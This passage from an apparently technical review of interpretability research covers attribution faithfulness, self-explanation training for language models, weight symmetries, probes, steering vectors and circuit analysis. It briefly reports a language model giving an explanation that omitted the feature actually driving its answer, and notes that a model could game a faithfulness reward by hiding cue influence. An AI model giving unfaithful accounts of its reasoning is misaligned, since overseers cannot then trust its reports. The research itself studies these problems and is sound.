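A heatmap centred on the tumour may not be more accurate, even though it will look better to a radiologist. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers predicted the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumour. If their own networks do the same, an accurate heatmap should highlight those parts too.

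The study used one dataset, one network design and one random seed. It didn't measure the consistency that the penalty was meant to produce, and gave only a few examples of flipped scans. It therefore shows that localisation can improve without faithfulness improving, but not how faithfulness changes when consistency improves by a known amount.

In the thermometer example, model B's scores changed because its behaviour changed, while model C's scores changed even though losing a thermometer had the same effect as before. We can't tell whether the brain-scan network is more like B or C, because each faithfulness test hid pixels in the order given by the network's own heatmap. The two networks therefore lost different parts of the scan. Hiding the same region from both, such as the tumour, would show whether the penalty had changed what they relied on.

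### Smoother and steadier attributions

Earlier studies mostly measured accuracy or the stability of the attributions. When Erion and colleagues penalised differences between the attribution scores of neighbouring pixels, the heatmaps became visibly smoother. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy fell from 93% to 85%. But on test pictures with a lot of random noise added, the networks trained with this penalty were more than twice as accurate as ordinary ones. Penalising plain gradients in the same way didn't produce this robustness. When they limited the loss of accuracy to 1%, the networks were only modestly more robust than ordinary ones.

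The paper's other penalties also improved predictions. Penalizing differences between the scores of related genes reduced the error in predicting how cancer cells respond to drugs, and favoring explanations that give most of the credit to a few features helped predict patients' deaths when data were limited.

The result on noisy pictures looks more like model B than model C. Model C behaves like an average of the two thermometers only when they nearly agree, so its advantage over model A would disappear once the noise was large. Erion and colleagues' networks kept their advantage at high noise levels, so the penalty had changed their behaviour well away from the training pictures. But the noise altered every pixel at once, so the result doesn't show whether any particular pixel's score is right. Erion and colleagues also ran 18 benchmarks of faithfulness, but these compared expected gradients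 with other attribution methods on the same models, not regularised networks with ordinary ones.

Other researchers wanted attributions to withstand attack. An attacker can often change a heatmap completely by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice, without changing the predicted label. Chen and colleagues (2019) searched near each training example for the altered copy with the largest attributions for the change in loss, then adjusted the network's weights to shrink those attributions.

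The plain-sum version of their penalty equals the change in loss, so adding it to the task loss gives the loss on the altered copy. Minimising that is adversarial training, an existing method in which a network learns from the worst nearby version of each example. Chen and colleagues compared it with penalties on the absolute attributions. These are their results on photographs of flowers:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy when attacks target the label | Overlap of the top 1,000 pixels when attacks target the heatmap |
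|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.76% | 0.00% | 8.12% |
| Adversarial | 83.82% | 41.91% | 55.87% |
| Absolute attributions | 85.29% | 24.26% | 64.68% |
| Adversarial plus absolute attributions | 82.35% | 47.06% | 66.33% |

The attributions became much more stable, and the networks became slightly less accurate. Chen and colleagues note that a robust attribution isn't necessarily correct, and they didn't test faithfulness separately. The attacks made only small changes, like those in training, and model C's scores would also be stable under small enough changes, so we can't tell whether the networks resemble model B or model C.

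Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, penalised curvature instead. If a function bends little near an input, its gradient can't change much there. They measured the bend by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. For ReLU networks they approximated this matrix by

$$H \approx W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

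where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $W$ contains the gradients of the logits. On CIFAR-10, this penalty made several kinds of attribution more stable under attack, with results comparable to those of adversarial training and sometimes better.

As the previous section showed, smoothness between the input and the baseline can also make gradients reflect the effect of removing a feature more faithfully. But the approximation uses only the probabilities and gradients at the training example itself, so two networks that agree on those get the same penalty, however sharply they curve elsewhere. Models B and C have the same outputs and gradients at every training record, so a penalty of this kind couldn't favour either. Wang and colleagues measured only how similar the attributions were before and after an attack, so their results don't show whether the attributions also became more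 faithful.

### Planted signals

Testing whether such attributions are right requires pictures in which the relevant part is known. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made such pictures by stacking two blocks in random order. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label. The other held the same square pattern in every picture, so it gave no information about the label.

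Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the square pattern almost never changed a prediction, so an explanation that accurately reflects the effect of removing a block should assign the pattern no importance. The gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the pattern, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

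Shah and colleagues traced the difference to feature leakage, in which the gradient also highlights places where the signal appears in other pictures. When they put the digit at the top of every picture, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit.

A function of two numbers shows how leakage can happen. Suppose one number is $1$ or $-1$ and determines the label, the other is 0, and either can come first. The function $x_1 + x_2$ classifies every case correctly. At the input $(1, 0)$ its gradient is $(1, 1)$, although resetting the second number to 0 changes nothing. The gradient still correctly describes the effect of small changes, because nudging the second number would alter the output. Shah and colleagues similarly prove that, for extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, a classifier with the largest possible margin can have an equally large gradient in every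 block where the signal might appear and zero gradient in blocks where it never does.

Adversarial training penalises a network when small changes to the empty block alter its output. This may be why it suppresses leakage, but Shah and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

The researchers also ran a test on real photographs. They trained a new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained on only the pixels with the smallest gradients. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the largest-gradient pixels from ordinary networks gave lower accuracy whenever the researchers kept under 40% of the picture, while those from adversarially trained networks gave higher accuracy. This test is less direct than the one with planted digits, because it measures what a new network can learn from the pixels and not what the original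 network used.

Among the studies of image networks, the experiment with planted digits gives the clearest sign of a real gain in faithfulness. Adversarial training moved the gradients towards the effects of blanking a block. This result is closer to model B than to model C, because turning model A into model C moved the scores away from the effects of removing a reading. The adversarial training did not reward a particular explanation, though the derivation by Chen and colleagues shows that it is related to training that does.

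### Showing a network where to look

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained networks on pictures with masks marking the region that justified each label. For two species of blue bird, for example, the mask marked the beak, because beak size is the visible difference between them.

Tao and Shokri alternated two training steps. In one, the network trained on the labels as usual. In the other, it processed a copy of the picture with everything outside the mask blanked out, and a layer inserted in the middle of the network learned to make the features of the full picture resemble those of the masked copy. This method avoids attributions, which they consider an unreliable guide to what a network attends to. It also keeps the two objectives from pulling the same weights in opposite directions at once, a problem they attribute to penalties on attributions.

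They measured how often ten networks trained on the same data made the same prediction. One task used simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads. After training on 50 pictures, agreement was 56.0% with labels alone, 60.0% with a penalty on gradients outside the mask, and 92.7% with their method. With 100 pictures, the gradient penalty reduced agreement from 58.9% to 47.0%, while their method raised it to 92.4%.

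Networks can agree and still be wrong. With 50 pictures, Tao and Shokri's networks were only about 75% accurate on this task. If two networks made independent mistakes, they would agree about 63% of the time. They agreed 92.7% of the time, so they must have given the same wrong answer on roughly a fifth of the pictures.

Tests on new pictures that follow the same rule give better evidence. Networks trained on 500 drawings of foxes and cats had to classify the heads alone, as triangles or circles. Accuracy was 76.4% with labels only, 79.5% with the gradient penalty and 89.0% with Tao and Shokri's method. Tao and Shokri also added a small square to the training pictures, whose position revealed the label, and tested the networks on pictures without it. Their method again gave the highest accuracy.

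The networks in these results look like model B. They used the intended feature on unfamiliar pictures, where a network like C would have gone back to its old behaviour. But Tao and Shokri didn't compute attributions for the trained networks, so the study shows that the networks changed, but not whether any explanation of them became more faithful.

### Explanations in words

Language models can explain their own answers in words, and two of the axioms have counterparts for these explanations. Suppose someone adds a cue to a question, such as an extra word or a hint about which answer the user prefers. The explanation should cite the cue if it changed the answer, as sensitivity(a) requires of scores, and should leave it out if it had no effect on the answer, as the dummy axiom requires.

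Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used this rule as a reward. One of their examples concerns Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. A model might say that Jordan did this to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", the explanation should mention the secrecy. During reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, each explanation earned a point if

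$$\text{the explanation mentions the cue} \iff \text{the cue changed the answer}$$

The measure of success was the correlation between mentioning a cue and being influenced by it. A model that always mentions the cue scores zero, as does one that never mentions it. Training raised the correlation from near zero to as high as 0.664 for two language models with 8 billion weights each. If half of all cues influence the model and the explanations mention half of all cues, a correlation of 0.664 means that the explanations correctly mention or omit a cue about 83% of the time. On question sets not used in training, the correlation reached 0.691.

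Cheah and colleagues also trained models just to answer yes or no when asked whether a cue had changed their answer. These models became good at this, with a correlation above 0.66. But they still seldom mentioned the influential cues when explaining their answers, so disclosure needed separate training.

A model can also earn the reward by no longer letting cues affect its answers and not mentioning them. A high correlation rules out a model that does only this, since some cues must still affect its answers, but it doesn't measure how much the answers changed during training. Cheah and colleagues also checked whether models were writing shorter explanations to avoid naming the wrong cue, or copying large parts of the question to be sure of naming the right one. They conclude that neither explains the gains.

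The trained property here is a form of faithfulness, so the improvement is real for cues of the kind used in training. Gains on other kinds of cues were weak. After training on inserted words, one of the two models improved somewhat on hints about the user's opinion, but the other didn't. After training on those hints, neither model improved on inserted words. This resembles model C, whose even scores are accurate only for the changes that training covered.

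### Naming the word that mattered

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models on explanations constructed to be faithful. For each text, they replaced one word at a time with a "redacted" marker to find the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's prediction. They used that word to construct explanations in three styles, in which the model had to name the word, rewrite the text with the word redacted, or replace it with another word that would reverse the prediction.

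An explanation counted as faithful if the change it described altered the model's prediction. The table shows the share of faithful explanations before and after training for the larger of two models, with 13 billion weights.

| Style | Sentiment of posts | Relation between two sentences | Topic of news headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
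| Redact the word | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Replace the word | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Across both models, the share rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of style and task. The scores for naming a word look low partly because the prediction often doesn't depend on any single word. For the larger model on the sentiment task, even the constructed explanations passed only 30.4% of the time, so its 25.5% after training is close to the limit.

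The gains transferred more consistently between explanation styles than to new tasks. When the models could name any number of words, training on the sentiment task raised the larger model's score on that task from 0.234 to 0.435. It also raised the model's scores on two tasks it hadn't trained on, by 0.072 and 0.044. The redaction and replacement styles didn't transfer well to new tasks. As an example of transfer between styles, learning to name the important word also made the model better at redacting or replacing it, although it hadn't trained on either.

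The training examples and two of the three tests use the same redaction marker. If the models respond oddly to the marker, this distorts both the training and those two tests. Improvement on the replacement-style test is therefore the most informative, because its edited text contains ordinary words instead of the marker.

The training also changed the models' answers. After the larger model learned to name words in news headlines, its accuracy on that task fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. A model with less settled predictions may change its answer more easily whichever word is removed, which would raise its faithfulness score without improving its explanations. We can't tell whether the result is more like B or C without comparing the effects of removing the chosen words and random words, both before and after training.

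### Predicting the next answer

A broader test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran it on 18 models, including leading ones of early 2026 such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a real case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

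$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain would be $0.09/0.30 = 30\%$. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. They were highest for diagnosing diabetes, at about 43% on average, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

Part of the gain may come from sensible reasoning that any good model could supply. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and for the GPT-5 family it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. A model's own explanations therefore contain some information about it that another model's explanations lack, but most of their predictive value doesn't depend on that information.

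Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and its explanation gave a preference for not taking action as the reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A preference for not taking action would have led it to go straight both times, so the explanation left out a feature that had affected the answer.

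Mayne and colleagues tested existing models and didn't train any to explain themselves better, so the comparison with B and C doesn't apply. Their test could help check the trained models of Cheah and Doi, because it uses neither inserted cues nor redaction. They suggest that developers could also use it as a training reward, but then it would no longer be an independent check.

### Training on the missing pieces

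Another approach is to train the model on the same kind of changes used to compute its attributions. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. During training, a mask marker replaces a random share of the words in each text, and the model learns to restore the missing words. Masked text therefore resembles its training data, and a word's attribution score is the change in output when the marker replaces that word.

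They also added a layer that expresses the output as a sum of contributions from recognisable topics, which they call concepts, and a remainder:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the logit for the word $y$, $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for. Completeness holds exactly, because the model computes its output this way. Changing a concept's activation in this layer also has exactly the effect that its contribution implies. A concept's name can still be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an activation labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender, which makes the label misleading even though the contribution is correct.

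They report that these constraints reduce performance by a small, fixed amount, regardless of model size. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Measures of how well the concepts worked, such as how much of the output passed through them, improved as models grew. Those measures don't test whether the sum of several words' scores predicts the effect of masking all of those words.

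In the thermometer example, this kind of training would solve part of the problem that the attribution penalty left unsolved. Suppose some training records have a marker in place of one reading, and the right output is still the temperature. Models A and C both depend on the first thermometer whenever the readings differ clearly. A network that did the same would make errors when that reading was missing, and the ordinary task loss would penalise them. A network that averaged whichever readings were present, much like a version of model B that handles missing readings, would make no such errors.

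Masking either reading alone would then leave the output unchanged, so both thermometers would score zero. Each score would be correct for removing one reading, although the output depends entirely on the two together. The new records would also not determine what the network does when both readings are present and disagree.

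## Symmetries of the weights and training that removes them

Many explanations describe a network's internal parts, such as a hidden unit, an attention head or a direction in the activations. This raises a problem, because many sets of weights can produce the same function. A weight symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input.

### Three ways to rewrite a network

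Reordering is the simplest symmetry. A layer of ReLU units with incoming weights $w_j$, biases $b_j$ and outgoing weights $a_j$ contributes

$$\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

to the next layer. Listing the units in a different order doesn't change the sum.

Rescaling works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(sz) = s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $s$. One can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by $s$ and divide its outgoing weight by $s$. Take the unit $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ and let $s = 10$, which gives $0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(20x - 10)$. At $x = 2$:

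| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the unit | 3 | 30 |
| Contribution to the output | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient with respect to the incoming weight | 6 | 0.6 |
| Gradient with respect to the outgoing weight | 3 | 30 |
| Incoming weight times outgoing weight | 6 | 6 |

A second unit with an activation of 5 is more active than the first before the rescaling and less active afterwards, although neither unit's contribution has changed. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, applied 200 random rescalings to a trained network with 20 hidden units. The outputs changed by about $10^{-17}$ on average, which is rounding error.

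A change of basis mixes the numbers in a layer. If the activations $h$ feed only into a linear map $W$, replacing $h$ with $Ah$ and $W$ with $WA^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the product $Wh$ unchanged. A ReLU rules out most such changes because it acts on each number separately.

An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector at each position, using weight matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and the dot product of a query and a key determines how strongly one position attends to another. No ReLU comes between the two matrices, so they affect the head only through their product $W_QW_K^\top$. Replacing them with $W_QM$ and $W_KM^{-\top}$, for any invertible $M$, therefore leaves the head's output unchanged. The two matrices that carry information out of the head can be changed in the same way. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that rotary position encoding,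 which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, rules out most of these changes for $W_Q$ and $W_K$ but none for the other pair.

The residual stream has much less freedom. Van Nierop (2024) explains in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* that every layer adds to the same running total, so all layers must use the same coordinates, and that normalisation permits only rotations. He counts about 1.47 million redundant parameters in the smallest GPT-2 (1.3% of the total), most of them in the attention heads.

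Some networks have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. For instance, if a ReLU unit is off for every input, changing its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a nonzero, though possibly small, share of weight settings has no such additional symmetries.

### What a claim about internals can depend on

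Let $\theta$ be the weights, $T$ a weight symmetry and $R(\theta)$ a measurement made inside the network. If $R(T\theta)$ differs from $R(\theta)$, the measurement partly reflects which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach. A claim about how the network computes its output should therefore stay the same under $T$, or change in a way that $T$ fully accounts for. For example, if $T$ reorders the units, their scores may be reordered in the same way. This requirement is weaker than implementation invariance for input attributions, because it still allows different explanations for networks that compute the same function with different circuits.

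An activation of 30 is a fact about a particular network, but it explains nothing about the output unless we also know that the outgoing weight is 0.3.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows what can happen when people overlook this. Engineers sometimes rank attention heads by the size of the gradients of their weights and delete the lowest. Multiplying a head's query weights by $1/c$ and its key weights by $c$ leaves its behaviour alone but changes the squared size of its gradient to

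$$S(c)^2 = a\,c^2 + \frac{b}{c^2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the squared sizes of the query and key gradients at $c = 1$. This grows without limit as $c$ increases. One can therefore produce any ranking at all, by taking the heads in the desired order and scaling each until its score exceeds the last.

Kim compared two versions of a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews. The versions made identical predictions, but the rankings of their heads disagreed about 4 of the 22 to delete. After the deletions, one version was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, about as good as guessing. This was the largest gap in 14 comparisons. Ordinary training seems to leave only mild imbalances, since Kim could balance the paired weights in eight public models with factors between 0.84 and 1.08. However, some tools for compressing models deliberately rescale weights, and rankings changed even under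 the mildest rescalings tested. Measuring the effect of removing each head, or balancing the weights before measuring gradients, always gave the same decisions for both versions.

### Steering vectors, probes and similarity

A steering vector is a list of numbers that someone adds to a language model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, work out that if a change of basis turns the activations $h$ into $Ah$ and the next layer compensates, adding $Av$ has exactly the same effect on the output as adding the steering vector $v$ had before the change.

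The effect is invariant, but the vector's entries, its length and its angle to other vectors are not. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose that $(1, 0)$ steers towards formality and $(0, 1)$ towards politeness. In the new coordinates they are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, so the angle between them falls from 90° to 45°. The right angle is therefore no evidence by itself that the network treats the two traits as unrelated. In the residual stream of a standard transformer, lengths and angles do survive, because only rotations are available, but individual entries don't.

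Venkatesh and Kurapath's main result is about a different ambiguity, which arises even when the weights are fixed. If adding some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer the model identically, and no one can tell from its behaviour which is the "real" direction. In tests on two language models, they added random vectors perpendicular to $v$, and classifiers for formality, sentiment and three other traits detected little difference. I find this less convincing than the proof, because the added vectors did affect the output in ways that the classifiers didn't measure. Steering the smaller model towards truthfulness moved its logits by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by another 118.

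Linear probes are small classifiers that people train to read a property, such as the topic of a text, from a network's activations. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider two networks that give equal logits on all inputs. They prove that the activations in the final layers must then be the same up to an invertible linear map, provided that both have the same number of dimensions and neither leaves any of them unused. (With biases in the last layer, the map can also include a shift.)

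If $h' = Ah$, a probe with weights $p$ on $h$ gives every input the same score as a probe with weights $A^{-\top}p$ on $h'$. With the matrix above, a probe that reads only the first number of $h$, with weights $(1, 0)$, becomes a probe with weights $(1, -1)$, which reads both numbers of $h'$. Whether a linear probe can detect the topic therefore doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but the claim that "the first number stores the topic" partly does.

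Probes that may use only a few of the available numbers can also succeed in one basis and fail in another. Lee and Kondor show that if a family of probes has a limited number of parameters, forms a linear space and has to work equally well in every basis, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the case of degree 1. The theorem about equal logits covers only the final layer, so earlier layers may differ by more than a change of coordinates.

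Researchers also compare networks with each other, or with brains, by checking which inputs each represents similarly. A common method takes the dot product of the activations for each pair of inputs. Rotating the activations doesn't affect these products, but stretching them does. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied an invertible map to the hidden layer of a digit classifier and compensated for it in the next layer, so the predictions stayed the same. The cosine similarity between two pictures' activations still changed by 0.13 on average, and a typical picture kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours.

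Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe a related problem that comes from the inputs. In their simplest example, each input is a direction on a circle. Four ReLU units have preferred directions 90° apart, and each responds to the half of the circle around its own. Now turn all four preferred directions by an angle $\varphi$. A linear readout can recover the input perfectly whatever $\varphi$ is. But for test inputs at 0° and 90°, the dot product of the activations is

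$$\sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi$$

which is 0 when $\varphi = 0$ and ½ when $\varphi = 45°$. The network seems to keep the two inputs apart in one case and to mix them in the other.

No change of basis maps the activations at $\varphi = 0$ to those at $\varphi = 45°$. With test inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the four lists of activations are linearly independent at $\varphi = 0$ but not at $\varphi = 45°$, and a change of basis can't alter whether they are independent. A comparison that is invariant to every change of basis could therefore still find a difference between two networks that perform the same task.

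| Object | Changes with the coordinates | Stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | Size of its activation; gradients of its weights | Its contribution to the next layer |
| Attention head | Its separate query and key weights and their gradients | $W_QW_K^\top$; where the head attends |
| Steering vector | Entries; length and angles, unless the change is a rotation | Effect on the output |
| Linear probe | Weights, and how many of them are zero | Score for each input |
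| Set of activations | Cosine similarities and nearest neighbours, unless the change is a rotation | Which properties a linear probe can read |

### Turning free coordinates into a constraint

One can train the network toward standard coordinates instead of reporting only invariant quantities. Terin does this for ReLU rescaling by penalizing the difference between the logarithms of each unit's incoming and outgoing weight sizes. On a small regression task, a weak penalty left the error almost unchanged (0.516, compared with 0.517 without the penalty), but a strong one raised it to 0.63.

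In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) had the more ambitious aim of reading a transformer's whole algorithm from its weights. Each prompt contained 64 example points with seven features each. A hidden rule that changed from prompt to prompt assigned every point to one of three classes, and the transformer had to classify one more point. Reordering the features the same way in every point shouldn't affect the answer, and renaming the classes should rename the answer accordingly. An ordinary transformer did about as well as standard statistical classifiers, but its weights had little visible pattern.

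This transformer stores ten numbers for each point, seven for the features and three for the label. During training, the researchers shuffled these numbers before each attention layer and reversed the shuffle afterwards:

$$Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(Z_\ell P_\ell)\,P_\ell^\top$$

Here $Z_\ell$ holds the numbers for all the points at layer $\ell$, and $P_\ell$ shuffles the features among themselves and the labels among themselves. The researchers drew a new shuffle for every prompt and layer. The layer could undo a fixed shuffle by learning the same weights in a different order, but no single set of weights can undo every shuffle. The layer therefore has to work in every ordering, which pushes training towards weight matrices with $PWP^\top = W$ for every $P$.

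With only two features, swapping them turns

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{into}\quad \begin{pmatrix} d & c \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}$$

so the matrix stays the same only if $a = d$ and $b = c$. For the full ten-by-ten matrices, the condition leaves 6 free numbers out of 100. The trained weights were simpler still, and two numbers per matrix were enough for a good approximation. Since shuffling makes no difference to weights like these, the researchers used it only in training and left it out when testing the network.

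They could then write each layer as a short calculation. Let $X$ contain the features of the labelled points and $Y$ their labels, centred so that each point's label numbers add up to zero. Then

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\alpha XX^\top + \gamma YY^\top\big), \qquad X \leftarrow X + \alpha' MX, \qquad Y \leftarrow Y + \gamma' MY$$

The matrix $M$ measures how similar the points are in both features and labels. Each layer adds to every point a weighted average of the points most similar to it, so the classes move apart. The test point starts without a label, moves towards points with similar features, and gradually takes on their label.

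The calculation suggests that unlabelled points should help too, by showing where the clusters are. Lutz and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts with eight labelled points and found that adding unlabelled ones raised its accuracy from about 75% to over 80%.

### Is it still the same network?

The researchers trained the symmetrised network separately from the ordinary one. It isn't the ordinary network in new coordinates, since a change of coordinates would leave the outputs exactly the same. The ordinary network might therefore solve the task in another way, and the readable calculation would then describe only the symmetrised network.

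Lutz and colleagues reply that the symmetrised network is a faithful proxy, because the two behave alike. They compared them on three measures:

- The probability given to the right class. After averaging five training runs of each kind, the symmetrised networks accounted for over 98% of the variation in the ordinary networks' probabilities.
- The gradient of the logits with respect to the test point. The rank correlation was above 0.95.
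- How sensitive the logits were to each example in the prompt. The correlation was about 0.8.

An ordinary and a symmetrised network agreed on both gradient measures about as well as two ordinary networks trained from different starting points. The ordinary and symmetrised networks also matched in accuracy across different numbers of layers, examples and features. The short calculation, with two numbers per matrix, accounted for about 90% of the variation in the ordinary network's outputs.

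This is good evidence of similar behaviour, but all three measures use only outputs and their gradients with respect to the input. Two functionally equivalent networks would match perfectly on them even if they used different algorithms. Matching on typical prompts doesn't guarantee equivalence either, as with models B and C in the thermometer example. A more direct test would be to translate the ordinary network's activations at some layer into the symmetrised network's coordinates, insert them into that network, and check whether its remaining layers still gave the right answer.

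The transformer was also unusually simple, with one attention head per layer, no MLPs and no normalisation, so it's unclear how far the method extends to language models.

### Algorithmic cores

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) avoids the problem of a replacement network by analysing trained networks as they are. He looks for what he calls an algorithmic core, a small set of directions in the activations that is necessary and sufficient for a task and recurs in separately trained networks.

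To find it, he collects the activations for many inputs in a matrix $H$ and the gradients of the output with respect to those activations in a matrix $J$. The leading components of $HJ^\top$ pick out directions that vary a lot and also matter to the output. The product doesn't depend on the basis, because the change in the activations cancels the change in the gradients:

$$(HA^\top)(JA^{-1})^\top = HJ^\top$$

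He then removes either the core or everything else from the activations and measures performance in each of four settings. In the last two rows of the table, the score is the chance that the model ranks a pair of prompts correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Networks | Size of the core | Performance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next symbol of a four-state random process | Three small transformers | 3 of 64 dimensions | 24–26% accuracy, down from 75% |
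| Add two numbers modulo 53 | Three small transformers | About 15 of 128 dimensions, growing to 50 with further training | Near chance |
| Choose a singular or plural verb | Six language models, with 124 million to 32 billion weights | 1 dimension | 0.25 or less |
| Work out who receives the drink in the Mary and John sentences | The same six models | 16 to 143 dimensions, at two places in the network | 0.53 to 0.69 |

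Keeping only the core preserved performance in every setting. Removing the verb core left the models with a score of 0.25, which is below chance, so they favoured the wrong verb rather than guessing.

In the random process, the cores of the three networks lay in almost perpendicular directions, but a linear map could translate between them nearly perfectly. For each core, Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicted the core's next state from its current one. The eigenvalues of these matrices, which don't depend on the basis, were $0.75 \pm 0.25i$ and 0.48 to 0.51, close to the true process's $0.75 \pm 0.25i$ and 0.50.

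The match is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it seems. The best prediction depends only on the current symbol, so a network only needs to store which of the four symbols it has just seen. If the core represents the symbols as any four points that don't lie in one plane, the fitted matrix is the true transition matrix in other coordinates, so the two matrices must have the same eigenvalues. The match shows that all three networks keep track of the symbol, but not how they turn it into a prediction.

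The results for verbs have a similar limitation, since any model that gets agreement right must somehow distinguish singular from plural. But they do show that the core direction can control behaviour. Given "The key next to the cabinets", reversing this direction cut one model's probability for "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised its probability for "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

The Mary and John sentences provide better evidence of a shared computation, because they involve a step from one core to another. Schiffman fitted a linear map from the core at the repeated name to the core at the final word. He then replaced the first core with the one from a sentence in which the names' roles were reversed. A model's own map explained 77% of the resulting change in the second core. Another model's map, translated into the first model's coordinates, explained 60% on average, and explained none of the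 change when the translation was wrongly matched.

In modular addition, the networks shared less. All three represented adding 1 as a set of rotations, but they used different rotations. Any one of 26 rotations would be enough to solve the task, so the cores shared only a type of mechanism.

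## Circuits in networks that behave alike

Implementation invariance suits attributions for input features, but it would be a flaw in a method for finding circuits, because circuits are supposed to describe how a network computes its output. If two networks produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, the method should find different circuits in them. It should also give a single answer for each network, since incompatible descriptions of the same mechanism can't all be right.

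### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network has only one explanation, using networks small enough to search completely. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first started from the network, ran each possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They tried to label every unit in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. A circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels on average. They then started from an algorithm and looked for groups of units that responded to interventions as the algorithm's intermediate steps would. They tried two algorithms by hand. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 minimal ways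 to map their steps onto the network's units.

The appendix lists 24 sets of labels for a single circuit in a similar network. Some of the ambiguity comes from the choice of cut-off between 0 and 1. If activations above −0.003 count as 1, one hidden unit is a NAND gate, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1. If the cut-off is 0.321, the same unit is a NOR gate, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Both labels are possible because the unit has at least three levels of activation and a logic gate allows only two.

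The circuit's output unit is ambiguous for another reason. It receives two signals, $p$ and $q$, and its behavior fits both "not $p$" and "$q$ and not $p$". These differ only when both signals are 0, and no input to the network produces that combination. An experimenter could find out which function the unit computes by forcing both signals to 0, so part of the count of 535.8 may reflect a weak test. However, the search that started from algorithms used interventions and still didn't distinguish between the two candidates.

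When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one set of labels. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, and preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

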